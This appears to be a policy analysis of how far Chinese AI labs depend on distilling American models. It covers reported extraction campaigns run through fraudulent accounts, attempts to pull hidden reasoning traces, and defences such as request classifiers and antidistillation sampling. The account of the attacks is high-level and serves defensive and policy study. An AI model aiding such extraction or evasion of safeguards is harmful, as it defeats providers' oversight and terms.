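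These examples don't show how much it helped simply to know that success was possible. The academics had some published details, and anyone could pay to use o1, even though OpenAI hid its reasoning traces. DeepSeek may also have already been working toward a reasoning model. It had published the training method later used for R1-Zero in early 2024, and *DeepSeek-R1* doesn't make clear whether the company ran the Qwen2-Math experiment before o1 came out. If it did, o1 may have encouraged DeepSeek to continue more than it helped DeepSeek decide what to try.

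After the leader has shown that something works, a follower still has to discover which details matter and then complete a training run, which might take three months, according to Epoch AI. MiniMax and Zhipu AI, another Chinese developer, spend more compute on experiments than on their final training runs. They would have little need to do so if they could learn everything from the leaders' releases.

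If the leader paused, a follower six months behind would still have about six months of the leader's demonstrated results to reproduce, so this kind of help would last until the follower had nearly caught up.

### What followers have invented

How far a follower could get after that depends partly on whether it can invent its own methods. Epoch AI cites group relative policy optimization (GRPO) and multi-head latent attention (MLA) as examples of methods DeepSeek invented.

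GRPO is the procedure described above, which compares a model's attempts with each other. The older standard method also trains a second model, usually about as large as the first, to predict how well each attempt will turn out. GRPO saves memory and compute by leaving out this second model. In DeepSeek's comparison on mathematics problems, the older method did much worse at its usual settings but nearly as well after careful tuning, so GRPO's main advantage is that it is cheaper and easier to use. MLA also saves money, by compressing the information a model stores about the text it has read so far.

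Other developers have taken up GRPO. Microsoft based its reinforcement learning on it, with two changes to make long runs more stable, but used a different design instead of MLA. In Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, an outside researcher calls R1 "quite influential" among people working on AI. But Microsoft was also catching up, since MAI-Thinking-1 was its first in-house reasoning model, so its use of GRPO shows one follower adopting another's invention. The leading developers OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep most of their training methods private, so it is hard to tell whether they use GRPO or MLA.

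The largest advances have come from companies with a lot of compute. Epoch AI's examples are modern language models built on the transformer, the scaling laws that predict how models improve with size and data, and reasoning models, all of which it credits to Google and OpenAI. It thinks this is partly because testing an idea properly takes so many chips. DeepSeek showed publicly, as OpenAI had not, that a model could learn to reason at length from rewards alone, but OpenAI's reasoning model o1 already existed by then. DeepSeek's record is good evidence that a follower can make known abilities much cheaper, but weaker evidence that it could find the next major advance before a leader does.

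### What a follower would lose

A follower that uses the outputs of frontier models would face higher costs without them, but the increase could be small for a single model. A laboratory with a good teacher model might skip a training run like R1-Zero's. That run was cheap, although today's runs are far larger.

The effect on compute could matter more. Epoch AI finds weak evidence that distillation can reduce several-fold the compute needed to reach a given level of ability. One of its examples is Olmo 3, an open model that beat others of its size on several tests after training on a sixth as many tokens. Distillation was only one part of how Olmo 3 was built, so Epoch AI treats sixfold as an upper limit on the saving in that case.

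A rough calculation converts such savings into time. If a follower's compute doubles every six months, as in Gan's main scenario, it would need this long to make up for losing them:

| Saving from distillation | Months of compute growth needed to replace it |
|---|---|
| Twofold | 6.0 |
| Threefold | 9.5 |
| Sixfold | 15.5 |

The delays would probably be shorter in practice, because the calculation assumes that the follower only waits for more chips. The follower could also hire experts, learn from open-weight models or improve its methods. Even so, a laboratory with few chips might lose more than Millidge suggests.

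These delays would also set the follower back only once, after which it would advance at its old speed. A follower with a low homegrown share would advance more slowly for as long as it had nothing to copy. Microsoft's experience suggests that at least the loss of starting examples would be temporary. When it had a better base model, it fine-tuned that model on about a million reasoning traces from its own earlier training and continued training from there. A laboratory that has built one reasoning model can therefore use it to start the next. It would still have to discover new methods without the leader's example, and neither R1-Zero nor MAI-Thinking-1 shows how long that would take.

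A pause would hurt followers less than losing access to frontier outputs would. If the leader stopped development but kept selling its existing models, followers could keep training on those models' outputs and would lose the benefit only as they caught up.

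## Reported copying campaigns and how much followers depend on them

DeepSeek and Microsoft report building reasoning models without copying a stronger model's reasoning traces. But American developers accuse several Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, of copying their models on a very large scale. A pause by the leader would slow those companies more if they need the copied material than if they copy mainly because it is cheap and convenient.

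### What the American developers reported

When DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, OpenAI accused it of extracting the hidden reasoning traces of OpenAI's models, according to Interconnects. In February 2026, OpenAI told the House Select Committee on China that DeepSeek employees had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions and were systematically collecting its models' outputs, according to Just Security, a website about law and national security. Google's threat intelligence group also reported attempts to extract the abilities of its Gemini models.

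Anthropic published the most detailed figures. On 23 February 2026 it said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had held over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In June it accused operators affiliated with Alibaba of another 28.8 million through almost 25,000 accounts. That campaign ran from 22 April to 5 June, which works out at about 640,000 exchanges a day. SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* (2026), from an American think tank on technology and national security, brings the two disclosures together:

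| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Abilities it was after, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, avoiding politically sensitive content |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | Agent work, coding, data analysis, operating a computer, vision |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | Coding as an agent, using tools |
| Alibaba | over 28.8 million | Agent reasoning, software engineering, long tasks |

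Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the companies reached it through false accounts and resellers. Anthropic says it identified the first three with high confidence from technical records. Some of those records led to particular researchers at DeepSeek, and others matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff.

Anthropic released a new Claude model while it was still watching MiniMax's campaign. Within 24 hours, MiniMax had moved nearly half of its traffic to the new model. MiniMax evidently considered the new model's outputs more useful than additional outputs from the old one, as one would expect if followers need something new to copy. The switch doesn't show how much the new outputs improved MiniMax's own model.

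DeepSeek also had Claude grade responses, which can supply the rewards for reinforcement learning on questions whose answers a computer can't check. Anthropic says some copiers use Claude to generate tens of thousands of practice tasks. This weakens Beren Millidge's argument that a rival's answers don't help with the hard parts of reinforcement learning, because a rival's model can write some of the practice tasks.

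### The US government's accusations

In April 2026 Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, sent federal agencies a memo accusing mostly China-based actors of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to copy American models, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). On 8 September the government named more companies and made stronger claims in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), a joint advisory from the National Security Agency, the federal cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI. The advisory names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (also known as Zhipu AI).

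The agencies say these companies have extracted billions of tokens through millions of requests since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They call distillation the "critical core" of the companies' model development and say it has made that development much faster and cheaper.

The agencies infer from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is the core of development. The inference is weak because a company can work hard to collect data that makes up a modest part of what its model learns. Billions of tokens are plenty for fine-tuning, but DeepSeek trained the base model behind R1 on 14.8 trillion.

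The advisory also contains some odd details. It lists twelve American models that DeepSeek supposedly used between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. At least eight of them came out after DeepSeek first released R1, and one, Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out in September 2025, after the period the advisory covers. DeepSeek released updated versions of R1 and V3 during 2025, which could explain some of the mismatch but not all of it. Moonshot's list includes GPT-3, which dates from 2020, and GPT-oss-20b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released for anyone to use. The main accusation could still be true, but these details are a reason not to rely on the advisory for which models were used to train which. They also do little to strengthen or weaken DeepSeek's account of how it trained the original R1.

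### The dispute over Kimi K3

Moonshot's Kimi K3, announced in mid-July 2026, came very close to the American frontier. SCSP puts it at 158 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, against 163 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. American officials accused Moonshot of stealing intellectual property to build K3. AI researchers replied that nobody had produced evidence of distillation, and some pointed to the model's technical innovations (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*).

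Chinese officials presented K3 as proof of homegrown innovation, but some Chinese developers and commentators were far less convinced (Li, 2026, *Kimi K3 under fire, part 3*).

In September the three American agencies said that Moonshot had extracted a significant amount of data from Fable 5 to train K3. Fable 5 came out only 37 days before K3, according to the pseudonymous writer scaling01 in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*. Epoch AI puts a full training run at roughly three months, so data from Fable 5 can't have been used in most of K3's training. It could have been used in the last stages, since fine-tuning is quick and MiniMax had shown that a company can redirect its data collection to a new model in a day. Moonshot also had much longer to learn from earlier Claude and GPT models.

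Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3 Tech Blog* describes a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, built on two of the company's own designs, Kimi Delta Attention and Attention Residuals. These designs are evidence of real research, but they don't rebut the accusation of copying. A company can easily use its own design, which affects how efficiently a model learns and runs, and still train the model on a rival's outputs, which affect what it learns.

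### How China replied

The Chinese government publicly denied the accusations. Its embassy in Washington called the claims in the April memo "pure slander", according to PC Gamer. The State Department then sent a cable that mentioned Moonshot and MiniMax and asked American diplomats around the world to raise the issue with other governments. TechRadar's report on the cable repeats the embassy's earlier statement that China "attaches great importance to the protection of intellectual property rights". After the September advisory, the foreign ministry called the accusations "groundless" and attributed China's progress to scientific and technological self-reliance, according to Osmonbekov (2026), in *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US*.

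Chinese officials were less categorical in private. When American officials raised the matter at talks in Chengdu in July, the Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique and said it was open to acting against intellectual property theft, but it made no concrete commitments. A Reuters investigation revealed this exchange in November, in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). Distillation is a standard technique, but that doesn't address the complaint about false accounts and broken terms of use.

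Reuters also reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. In a November 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University describe turning about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 into 10,750 training examples in two languages for one of Alibaba's Qwen models. Alibaba researchers wrote in April 2025 that they had used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to produce training material in languages other than Chinese for smaller Qwen models. The government documents encourage distillation, partly to make AI cheaper for manufacturers, but don't instruct companies to distil American models.

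These papers are especially good evidence that copying happens, because the people who did the copying wrote them. But they describe fairly small projects, so they can't confirm the millions of exchanges that Anthropic reports. The Shanghai researchers also warned that relying too much on distillation could stifle original work and leave developers waiting for someone else's breakthroughs. If so, a pause by the leader might slow those developers too.

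### What the campaigns establish

Several Chinese companies very likely copied American models against the models' terms of use, through tens of millions of exchanges. The exact numbers are less certain. SCSP warns that they are a provider's allegations, which nobody has independently verified. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google compete with the companies they accuse, and the American government is China's rival. Anthropic also used its February findings to argue for controls on chip exports, which it had long supported. But its figures cover only the traffic it detected on its own models, so the total across all American models could easily be higher.

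The campaigns don't show how much the copying improved the Chinese models. Measuring that would require comparing a model trained on the copied material with one trained without it. Anthropic says that Chinese advances depend "in significant part" on extracted capabilities, but its evidence covers only the extraction itself. One American official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with how Chinese developers work disagreed, calling it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

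The timing fits poorly with Washington's view. SCSP estimates from a chart that the best Chinese model trailed the best American one on the Epoch Capabilities Index by about 26 points in September 2023, about 3 in January 2025 and about 9 in November 2025. The American agencies date the campaigns from late 2024, so most of the narrowing probably came before they began, and the gap widened while they were under way.

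The copying may still have helped, since the gap might have grown more without it. The phrase "at least late 2024" also allows for earlier campaigns, and OpenAI says DeepSeek used copying to make R1, the model behind the 3-point gap in January 2025. But if distillation was the main reason the gap narrowed, much of the important copying must have happened before the period covered by the large published numbers.

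### Estimates of how much copying helps

According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, and OpenAI spent even more. Yet Chinese models had not fallen far behind. Epoch AI asks whether anything helps companies with little compute enough to make up for a tenfold disadvantage.

Clever engineering alone probably doesn't narrow the gap between follower and leader, because it would have to help the follower more. Brendan Burke, an analyst at the research firm Futurum Group, told Osmonbekov that Chinese laboratories had cut the complexity of attention, the calculation that relates each piece of text to the others, by a factor of about ten. That is a large saving, but Chinese companies often publish their models and methods, so American companies can adopt the same improvement. If both sides save equally, a tenfold gap between them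 doesn't shrink.

Distillation helps the follower more, since the leader has no stronger outside model to learn from. Epoch AI compared Qwen models distilled from R1 with ordinary Qwen models. Distillation seemed to have the same effect as several orders of magnitude more pretraining compute on competition mathematics, but only several times more on PhD-level science. Because the two results differed so much, single benchmarks seemed a poor guide, so Epoch AI also looked at Olmo 3, where the saving was at most sixfold, and at OpenAI's small models. People preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time, although the smaller model probably has several times fewer parameters.

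Epoch AI concludes that distillation probably narrows the tenfold gap without closing it. If the saving is between threefold and sixfold, a tenfold disadvantage shrinks to between 1.7-fold and 3.3-fold. Epoch AI rightly calls this a weak guess, because its examples measure different things, such as parameters or training tokens. The examples also involve teacher models that the developers owned or could download, while a company copying Claude gets only the text that Claude's customers see.

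Nathan Lambert of Interconnects estimated the amount of data by assuming that each exchange contained 10,000 to 25,000 tokens, which gives Moonshot and MiniMax 150 to 400 billion tokens between them. He thinks the copied data could help because the fine-tuning data for Olmo 3, which he worked on, came to 20 billion tokens, and he thinks ten times as much would have been reasonable. On the same assumption, Alibaba's exchanges would contain 290 to 720 billion tokens.

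Even so, Lambert doubts that distillation is crucial to what Chinese laboratories can do, or that anyone could easily express its effect in months. Using another model's outputs in training is a research problem, since outputs from some models make the new model worse. He also sees distillation partly as a way of renting compute. Companies that can't buy enough chips pay to use an American model, which is far easier than smuggling tens of thousands of chips and setting them up. A former Alibaba engineer described the same attraction to Reuters, saying that an American model answers a hard question once and the Chinese team can use the answer repeatedly.

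The number of tokens per exchange is a guess, and Lambert calls quantity a crude measure. He expected DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges to have a negligible effect on its next model, but on his assumption they contain 1.5 to 3.75 billion tokens, and Epoch AI notes that about 4 billion were enough to distil R1. Ye and colleagues greatly improved a model's mathematics with only 817 examples. Lambert may still be right, since DeepSeek spread its exchanges over several purposes and probably involved only a small team, but the low count alone doesn't show that the effect was negligible.

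Gavin Leech tried to break down one model, Kimi K3, in a rough estimate. This comes closer to showing how much followers depend on copying than a token count does. But it is one person's quick judgement about one model, and *America First* reprints it without knowing how confident Leech was in it.

Any such breakdown is also ambiguous because the causes work together. Suppose a model scores 40 on some test with neither a good base model nor distilled data, 50 with either one alone and 80 with both. Removing either one from the full model lowers the score by 30 points, even though the two together added only 40. We can defensibly credit distillation with the 30 points lost by removing it or the 10 points it adds on its own. For a pause, the higher figure is the better guide because it measures what the follower would lose from its present position. But it covers only what a model can do today,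 while the homegrown share describes how fast the next models would improve.

In *Why Do (Some) Chinese AI Labs Distill?*, Kevin Xu draws on visits and conversations to explain distillation as a quick fix for a shortage of good training data. He found no full-fledged Chinese industry that pays experts to produce such data, and one team told his group that it had tried some vendors and found the quality poor. He therefore expects independent companies to depend on copying more than large technology companies do.

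Xu's evidence comes from companies that had an obvious reason to play down their dependence when talking to a visitor. He wrote on 16 June that Anthropic hadn't caught any of the big technology companies, but that same month Anthropic reported more exchanges by Alibaba than by the other three companies combined. Xu had allowed that such companies might copy too, and Alibaba could be copying a lot without needing to, because copying is cheaper than using its own data and staff. If so, the volume of copying is very weak evidence of dependence, for the independent companies too. The poor quality of Chinese data vendors also suggests that the "temporary setback" he predicts could last a while.

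TMTPost's *美国大模型为何再度领先？* ("Why are American models ahead again?"), published in December 2026, gives a more pessimistic Chinese view. It says Chinese models caught up quickly through engineering and distillation, but the distillation channel is narrowing and China needs a self-sufficient research system. This is industry commentary, not a measurement, but it comes from people with no obvious interest in flattering American laboratories.

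### Which American help would stop in a pause

Distillation is only one way in which the United States helps Chinese developers. That is the starting point for tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, a December post on the forum LessWrong. They want to know what the gap would look like if American companies slowed down. To find out, they divide Chinese capabilities into a homegrown part, which comes from domestic compute, talent and data, and a part derived from the United States. The second part includes:

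- smuggled compute
- distillation from American models
- reinforcement-learning environments (sets of practice tasks) bought from suppliers
- espionage and researchers returning from abroad
- the use of American models as tools.

They single out distillation because it plausibly matters a lot and is relatively fixable.

The list usefully corrects estimates that treat distillation as the only American help. But it sorts capabilities by origin, and a pause would remove only some of the American contribution. Smuggled chips would keep working, returning researchers would still know what they had learned, and Chinese engineers could still use models already on sale to write code. The follower would lose new outputs, new ideas and new demonstrations of what is possible. A company with thousands of smuggled chips could therefore have gained much of its capability from the United States and still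 keep most of its speed if it could learn nothing more from the leader.

### The range of homegrown shares

The compute gap reported by Epoch AI can be used to estimate roughly what share of a follower's progress comes from its own research. Suppose a follower keeps pace with the leader on a tenth of the compute, and its researchers are about as good. Its own research then accounts only for the speed possible with that much compute, and the rest must come from learning from others. Gan assumes that research speed grows with the square root of compute, which makes the follower's own share √0.1, or about 32%. If speed is proportional to compute, the share is 10%.

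MiniMax and Zhipu AI are small companies, and Alibaba or ByteDance may have much more compute. The second row of the table shows a follower with a third of the leader's compute, a figure chosen for illustration:

| Follower's compute | Homegrown share if speed grows with the square root of compute | Homegrown share if speed is proportional to compute |
|---|---|---|
| A tenth of the leader's | 32% | 10% |
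| A third of the leader's | 58% | 33% |

For a follower six months behind whose copying slows near parity, the earlier catch-up formula turns these shares into 8 to 15 months.

The homegrown share in the table depends heavily on the assumption that researchers are equally good. If a shortage of chips has made Chinese researchers more efficient, as Burke suggests, their homegrown share is higher than the table shows. Lambert thinks they are only slightly more efficient. Epoch AI expects the companies with the most compute to have the best researchers, which would lower the share.

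Lambert's and Xu's judgements fit a share of 60% or more, but they considered only the loss of distillation, and a follower would lose other things in a pause as well. The American agencies' claim that distillation is the core of Chinese development suggests a share of less than half. The evidence is compatible with anything from about 10% to 60%, and somewhat more is possible for the strongest companies. Gan's 19% falls inside this range but does not independently support it. A halted leader might therefore have well over a year, or only a little more than the calendar lag.

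Two comparisons would narrow this range. The accused companies could run the later stages of a model's training twice, with and without outputs from American models, and compare the results, though they have little reason to publish them. Anthropic knows which abilities each company was collecting and when, so it could let independent researchers check whether the company's next model improved more at those abilities than at ones it hadn't targeted. If MiniMax's models improved just as quickly at tasks that MiniMax never sent to Claude, the copying probably mattered less than one would expect from its volume.

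Better figures on total compute would also help. Epoch AI has too little data on Chinese companies' overall compute budgets, so it uses the compute behind individual models as a partial substitute. But even perfect figures wouldn't show how well a follower would do over several generations without new American models.

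## Contract bans, access limits and government action against copying

If followers depend heavily on copying, a leader could try to stop them and use the extra lead time to work on safety. Hansen (2026) argues in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* that a law against distillation would give the United States time to develop its models safely. This would work only if the law, or some other measure, stopped much of the copying and followers couldn't easily replace what they had gained from it.

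### What the contracts forbid

The terms of use for Claude and GPT generally forbid customers to build competing language models with them, according to Interconnects' *The distillation panic*. They don't forbid all distillation, and OpenAI offers tools that let business customers distil its models into custom versions, according to *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Other developers are more permissive. DeepSeek, for example, released R1 under a licence that lets anyone train other models on its outputs.

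It isn't always clear when a competing model has been built from another. Suppose a developer uses GPT to write training data for a small model that turns PDFs into clean text, then trains a new language model on millions of documents the small model has processed. Nathan Lambert of Interconnects asks whether the new model is distilled from GPT, and the answer isn't obvious. Developers also rarely enforced these terms. Until the recent Chinese cases, Lambert knew of only one prominent instance of a developer restricting a company's accounts.

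A contract binds only those who agreed to it. Someone who has no OpenAI account and downloads a stranger's ChatGPT conversations hasn't agreed to OpenAI's terms. A company that trains on an open-weight model hasn't agreed to Anthropic's terms either, even if the model's developer broke them by copying Claude. This gap is serious because, as CNAS points out, once one Chinese developer has copied an American model's abilities, the others can freely distil them from its model.

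### Taking a copier to court

An American developer could try four kinds of legal claim over copying. The table draws partly on *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026), a commentary published by the Institute for Law & AI.

| Claim | What the developer must prove | Possible remedy | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breach of contract | The copier accepted the terms and broke them | Damages, or an order to stop | The account holder may be a reseller or a false name |
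| Copyright | The copier reproduced a protected work that the developer owns | Damages, or an order to stop | Text written by AI alone has no human author |
| Trade secrets | The copier improperly acquired information that the developer took reasonable steps to keep secret | Damages, criminal penalties or sanctions | Any customer can see ordinary outputs |
| Computer misuse | The copier entered a system, or part of one, without permission | Damages or criminal penalties | Breaking the terms of use is usually not enough |

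Copyright is the weakest of the four because American law protects a model's output only if a person contributed enough of the authorship, and distillation doesn't copy the model's software code.

Sokhansanj also thinks a trade-secret claim would very probably fail. In *Compulife Software v. Newman*, a federal appeals court let a trade-secret claim over the mass collection of life-insurance quotes proceed, even though anyone could look up the quotes online. But those quotes came from a proprietary database, and the case also involved alleged copying of code. In a more recent lawsuit, the plaintiff claimed that jailbreaking a model (using prompts to get around its restrictions) had misappropriated trade secrets. The parties settled before the court decided whether it had.

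Sokhansanj accepts that the argument would change if copiers could obtain full reasoning traces that the developer keeps private, but saw no evidence of this in July 2026. Anthropic has since provided some evidence. It encrypts Claude's reasoning so that customers can't read it, but in October it said its new defences had sharply reduced the number of reasoning tokens that copiers were extracting, so copiers must have been getting some. A trade-secret claim over reasoning now looks stronger, though Anthropic would still have to prove which company took what.

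Sokhansanj considers the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking, more promising. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court read part of the Act narrowly, so a customer who uses permitted access for a forbidden purpose generally doesn't violate it. A customer who gets back in under a false identity after the developer has cut off access may violate it. In *United States v. Cuomo*, an appeals court upheld the convictions of defendants who had entered other people's credentials on a public website to reach protected records.

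The companies that Anthropic accuses are in China, so a developer that won in an American court might have trouble collecting damages or enforcing an order. Microsoft's December 2024 lawsuit against a service that resold stolen access to OpenAI models illustrates the difficulty. CNAS reports that the named defendants were in Hong Kong, Vietnam, Iran and the United Kingdom, though the case concerned fake sexual images rather than distillation. Such services can also reopen under new names.

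Lawsuits can take years and followers are only months behind, so the copied model would probably be obsolete by the time a court ruled. Legal action might deter some companies that do business in the United States, but it would add almost nothing to a lead that a developer wants to use next year.

### Limiting what copiers can collect

Developers can act faster through their own systems. Anthropic's refusal to sell Claude in China extends to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Firms Hit Claude with Distillation Attacks, Anthropic Warns*. The tens of thousands of false accounts that Anthropic has reported show that a regional ban achieves little by itself. CNAS found that one large Chinese reseller lists the cost of banned accounts among its normal operating expenses, so bans raise its costs more than they block its access.

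On 12 October 2026 Anthropic reported much better results from a set of newer defences. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) gives early evidence that they had reduced the data copiers harvested by around 90 to 99%. The Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn describes the system in more detail in 许, in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* ("Anthropic reports progress against distillation"):

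- Anthropic restricts what customers can do with Claude's hidden reasoning.
- A two-stage classifier, a program that sorts requests, looks for attempts to extract that reasoning. It wrongly flags fewer than 0.1% of legitimate requests.
- Accounts that keep trying get tighter usage limits, and Anthropic charges them even for blocked requests. It has banned tens of thousands of accounts, some within two hours of an attack.

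Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains the restrictions on Claude's hidden reasoning. Customers who build software on Claude send the encrypted reasoning back with each new message so that the model can continue its work. Claude now accepts the reasoning only if the earlier conversation is unchanged. The rule covers every account on the two newest models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, but only accounts opened since 31 August on four earlier ones. On most of these models, an account also can't use reasoning produced for another customer's account.

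These defences have drawbacks for both legitimate customers and Anthropic. Some developers edited conversations for legitimate reasons, such as shortening them, and must now rewrite their software. If they drop the reasoning instead, the model may produce many more tokens, which they pay for. With a false-alarm rate just below 0.1%, a company that sends a million legitimate requests a day could have nearly a thousand of them blocked, and it would pay for those too. Anthropic also says it has given up meaningful revenue by refusing trillions of tokens of paid traffic from copiers. Even on Lambert's highest assumption, the exchanges Anthropic reported in February and June came to about 1.1 trillion tokens, so there was probably a lot of copying beyond those campaigns.

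It is less clear how much this slows a rival. In Anthropic's own test, a student trained on full reasoning traces from Claude Opus 4.8 solved 80.4% of the problems on SWE-bench Verified, which tests fixing real software bugs, while a student trained on summaries solved 71.8%. This suggests that reasoning traces matter for software work, which NVIDIA's comparison of two teachers had put in doubt. But the second student solved about 89% as many problems as the first. If followers could recover three fifths of the difference, as Zhang and colleagues did in their experiment, hiding the reasoning would lower their score by only about 3.4 points.

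Cutting the amount of data by 90 to 99% would probably reduce the benefit of copying by less. Lambert estimated that Moonshot and MiniMax took 150 to 400 billion tokens. A cut of that size would still have left them between 1.5 and 40 billion, and about 4 billion were enough to distil R1. The comparison is rough because Lambert's figure isn't limited to reasoning. Still, a follower that chose its questions well might keep much of the benefit with a small fraction of the data.

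Copiers can also turn to other companies' models. Anthropic has urged other developers and platforms to adopt similar defences for this reason.

Another approach is to let customers see the text but make it less useful for training. Antidistillation sampling selects words partly so that a student model trained on them will learn less, while aiming to keep the answer useful to people. Strengthening this effect raises the risk of worse answers for paying customers. The title of one paper, *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, suggests that the protection may also be temporary.

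A leader could also try to limit how much its models help rivals with research. In June 2026 Anthropic announced hidden safeguards that made Claude Fable 5 less effective at some AI development work. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about language models, quotes the company's estimate that they would affect about 0.03% of traffic. Anthropic apologised after an angry reaction, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in Fortune. It promised that an older model, Opus 4.8, would answer flagged requests and that users would see each time this happened. In a statement quoted in a second post by Willison (2026), Anthropic explained that it had hidden the safeguards because users can probe visible ones, which therefore have to be sturdier and take longer to build. Customers evidently want to know when a company weakens a product they pay for, even if secrecy would work better against copiers.

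Releasing a model later is the surest way to keep its outputs from copiers. *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away* (Elbaum, 2026) proposes giving the American military exclusive access to some new models before the public gets them, and compensating the companies for lost revenue. A recent executive order already sets up early federal access to certain models for up to 30 days before release. In the models of copying described earlier, each month of delay adds a month to the leader's true lead over a follower that learns only from released models, provided the leader keeps up its research. Safety testers could use the same month, but Elbaum wants the military to use it to put the models to work.

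### Sharing evidence between companies

A copier can spread its requests over several companies so that none of them sees the whole campaign. A developer doesn't even see every request made to its own models. When a customer uses Claude through Amazon's cloud, the request goes to Amazon, which promises not to share inputs or outputs with the model's developer. Services that forward requests to many models know who sent them, but they don't have to tell the developers.

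Anthropic, OpenAI and Google already exchange some information through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. They share little about distillation because they aren't sure what antitrust law allows competitors to tell each other, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. CNAS identifies another possible obstacle, the Stored Communications Act, which limits what providers can disclose about their customers' communications.

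CNAS therefore recommends that the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission issue guidance that such sharing is legal if it excludes the content of customers' messages. The two agencies issued similar guidance for cybersecurity in 2014. Companies could then exchange hashes, digital fingerprints that show whether two companies have received the same prompt without revealing what it says. CNAS also wants xAI, which was outside the Forum in June, and the forwarding services to join.

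This proposal is probably the cheapest and the one with the fewest opponents. Sokhansanj, who opposes treating distillation as theft, also supports it. Its value depends on the companies' own defences, since knowing about a copying campaign helps a company only if it is willing to refuse the copier as a paying customer.

### What the US government has done and could do

In a memo of 23 April 2026, the White House science office promised to share intelligence with American developers and help them coordinate and develop best practices. On punishment, it promised only to "explore a range of measures". Uren (2026), in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, doubted that any of this would worry Chinese laboratories.

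The main bill in Congress is the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act (H.R. 8283), which the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved unanimously on 22 April. According to Just Security, the government would have 180 days to identify the companies that had copied American models and the networks that supplied them with false accounts. It would publish a list of attackers, and a committee of several departments would then vote on adding each company to the Entity List, which restricts exports to the companies on it. The president could also choose to freeze a company's American assets. Just Security considers this discretion useful because it leaves the president something to bargain with.

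The bill had not become law by mid-November, when Hansen was still urging Congress to pass it. If Congress doesn't pass it by early January 2027, it will have to start again. Even if a new version became law on the first day of 2027, the government could take until the end of June to name the copiers.

Adding a company to the Entity List might not stop it from using American models. According to CNAS, the Commerce Department doesn't currently count access to a model over the internet as an export it can control. For example, Zhipu is already on the list, as a November report by the House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on China (2026) mentions, yet Anthropic says the company distilled the hacking abilities of leading American models.

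CNAS proposes two ways to close this gap. Congress could pass the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the Commerce Department regulate access over the internet. The president could act faster by declaring a national emergency and forbidding American companies to serve named copiers. CNAS would begin with blocking sanctions on the resellers and a ban on services to the Chinese developers, then impose blocking sanctions on the developers too if they kept copying. It also suggests that the National Security Agency help identify copiers, and that the government warn banks about payments to resellers and put pressure on the places where resellers operate, mainly Hong Kong and Singapore.

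Blocking sanctions could hurt a company that wants customers and investors around the world, but they would also hurt Americans. Cloud companies would have to screen their customers more carefully, and many American businesses have built products on Chinese open-weight models. The administration has been cautious so far. Treasury Secretary Bessent threatened sanctions on 21 July (Fedasiuk, 2026, *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*), but as of mid-October the government had not put any Chinese open-weight developer on the Entity List over distillation (Zhou, 2026, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*).

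Several other proposals would do less to stop copying. A bill introduced on 1 October would bar the federal government from buying Chinese models or software built on them, and the Senate's defence bill contains a similar rule for the Defense Department. Both rules would reduce the copiers' sales but leave them free to copy. Another October bill would have the government's standards agency advise companies on defending themselves (Johnson, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*). The two House committees also found that American firms help supply the data that trains Chinese models, a trade that measures against distillation alone wouldn't affect.

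IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* argues that the White House memo needs to be paired with a policy on advanced chips. Anthropic also wants both, and its *2028* paper cites a study estimating that stricter chip controls would leave America with about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector. Chip controls limit what followers can do with copied data and slow the research they might do instead of copying.

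### Objections to a crackdown

American companies also copy each other. At the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, OpenAI's lawyer asked whether Musk's company xAI had distilled OpenAI's technology. Musk replied that "generally AI companies distill other AI companies" and, when pressed, answered "Partly." Lambert's institute has distilled open and closed models to build Olmo, and NVIDIA distilled its Nemotron models largely from Chinese ones. Fedasiuk concludes that the government should punish industrial-scale fraud but not restrict distillation itself, since any legitimate customer can turn a model's answers into training data.

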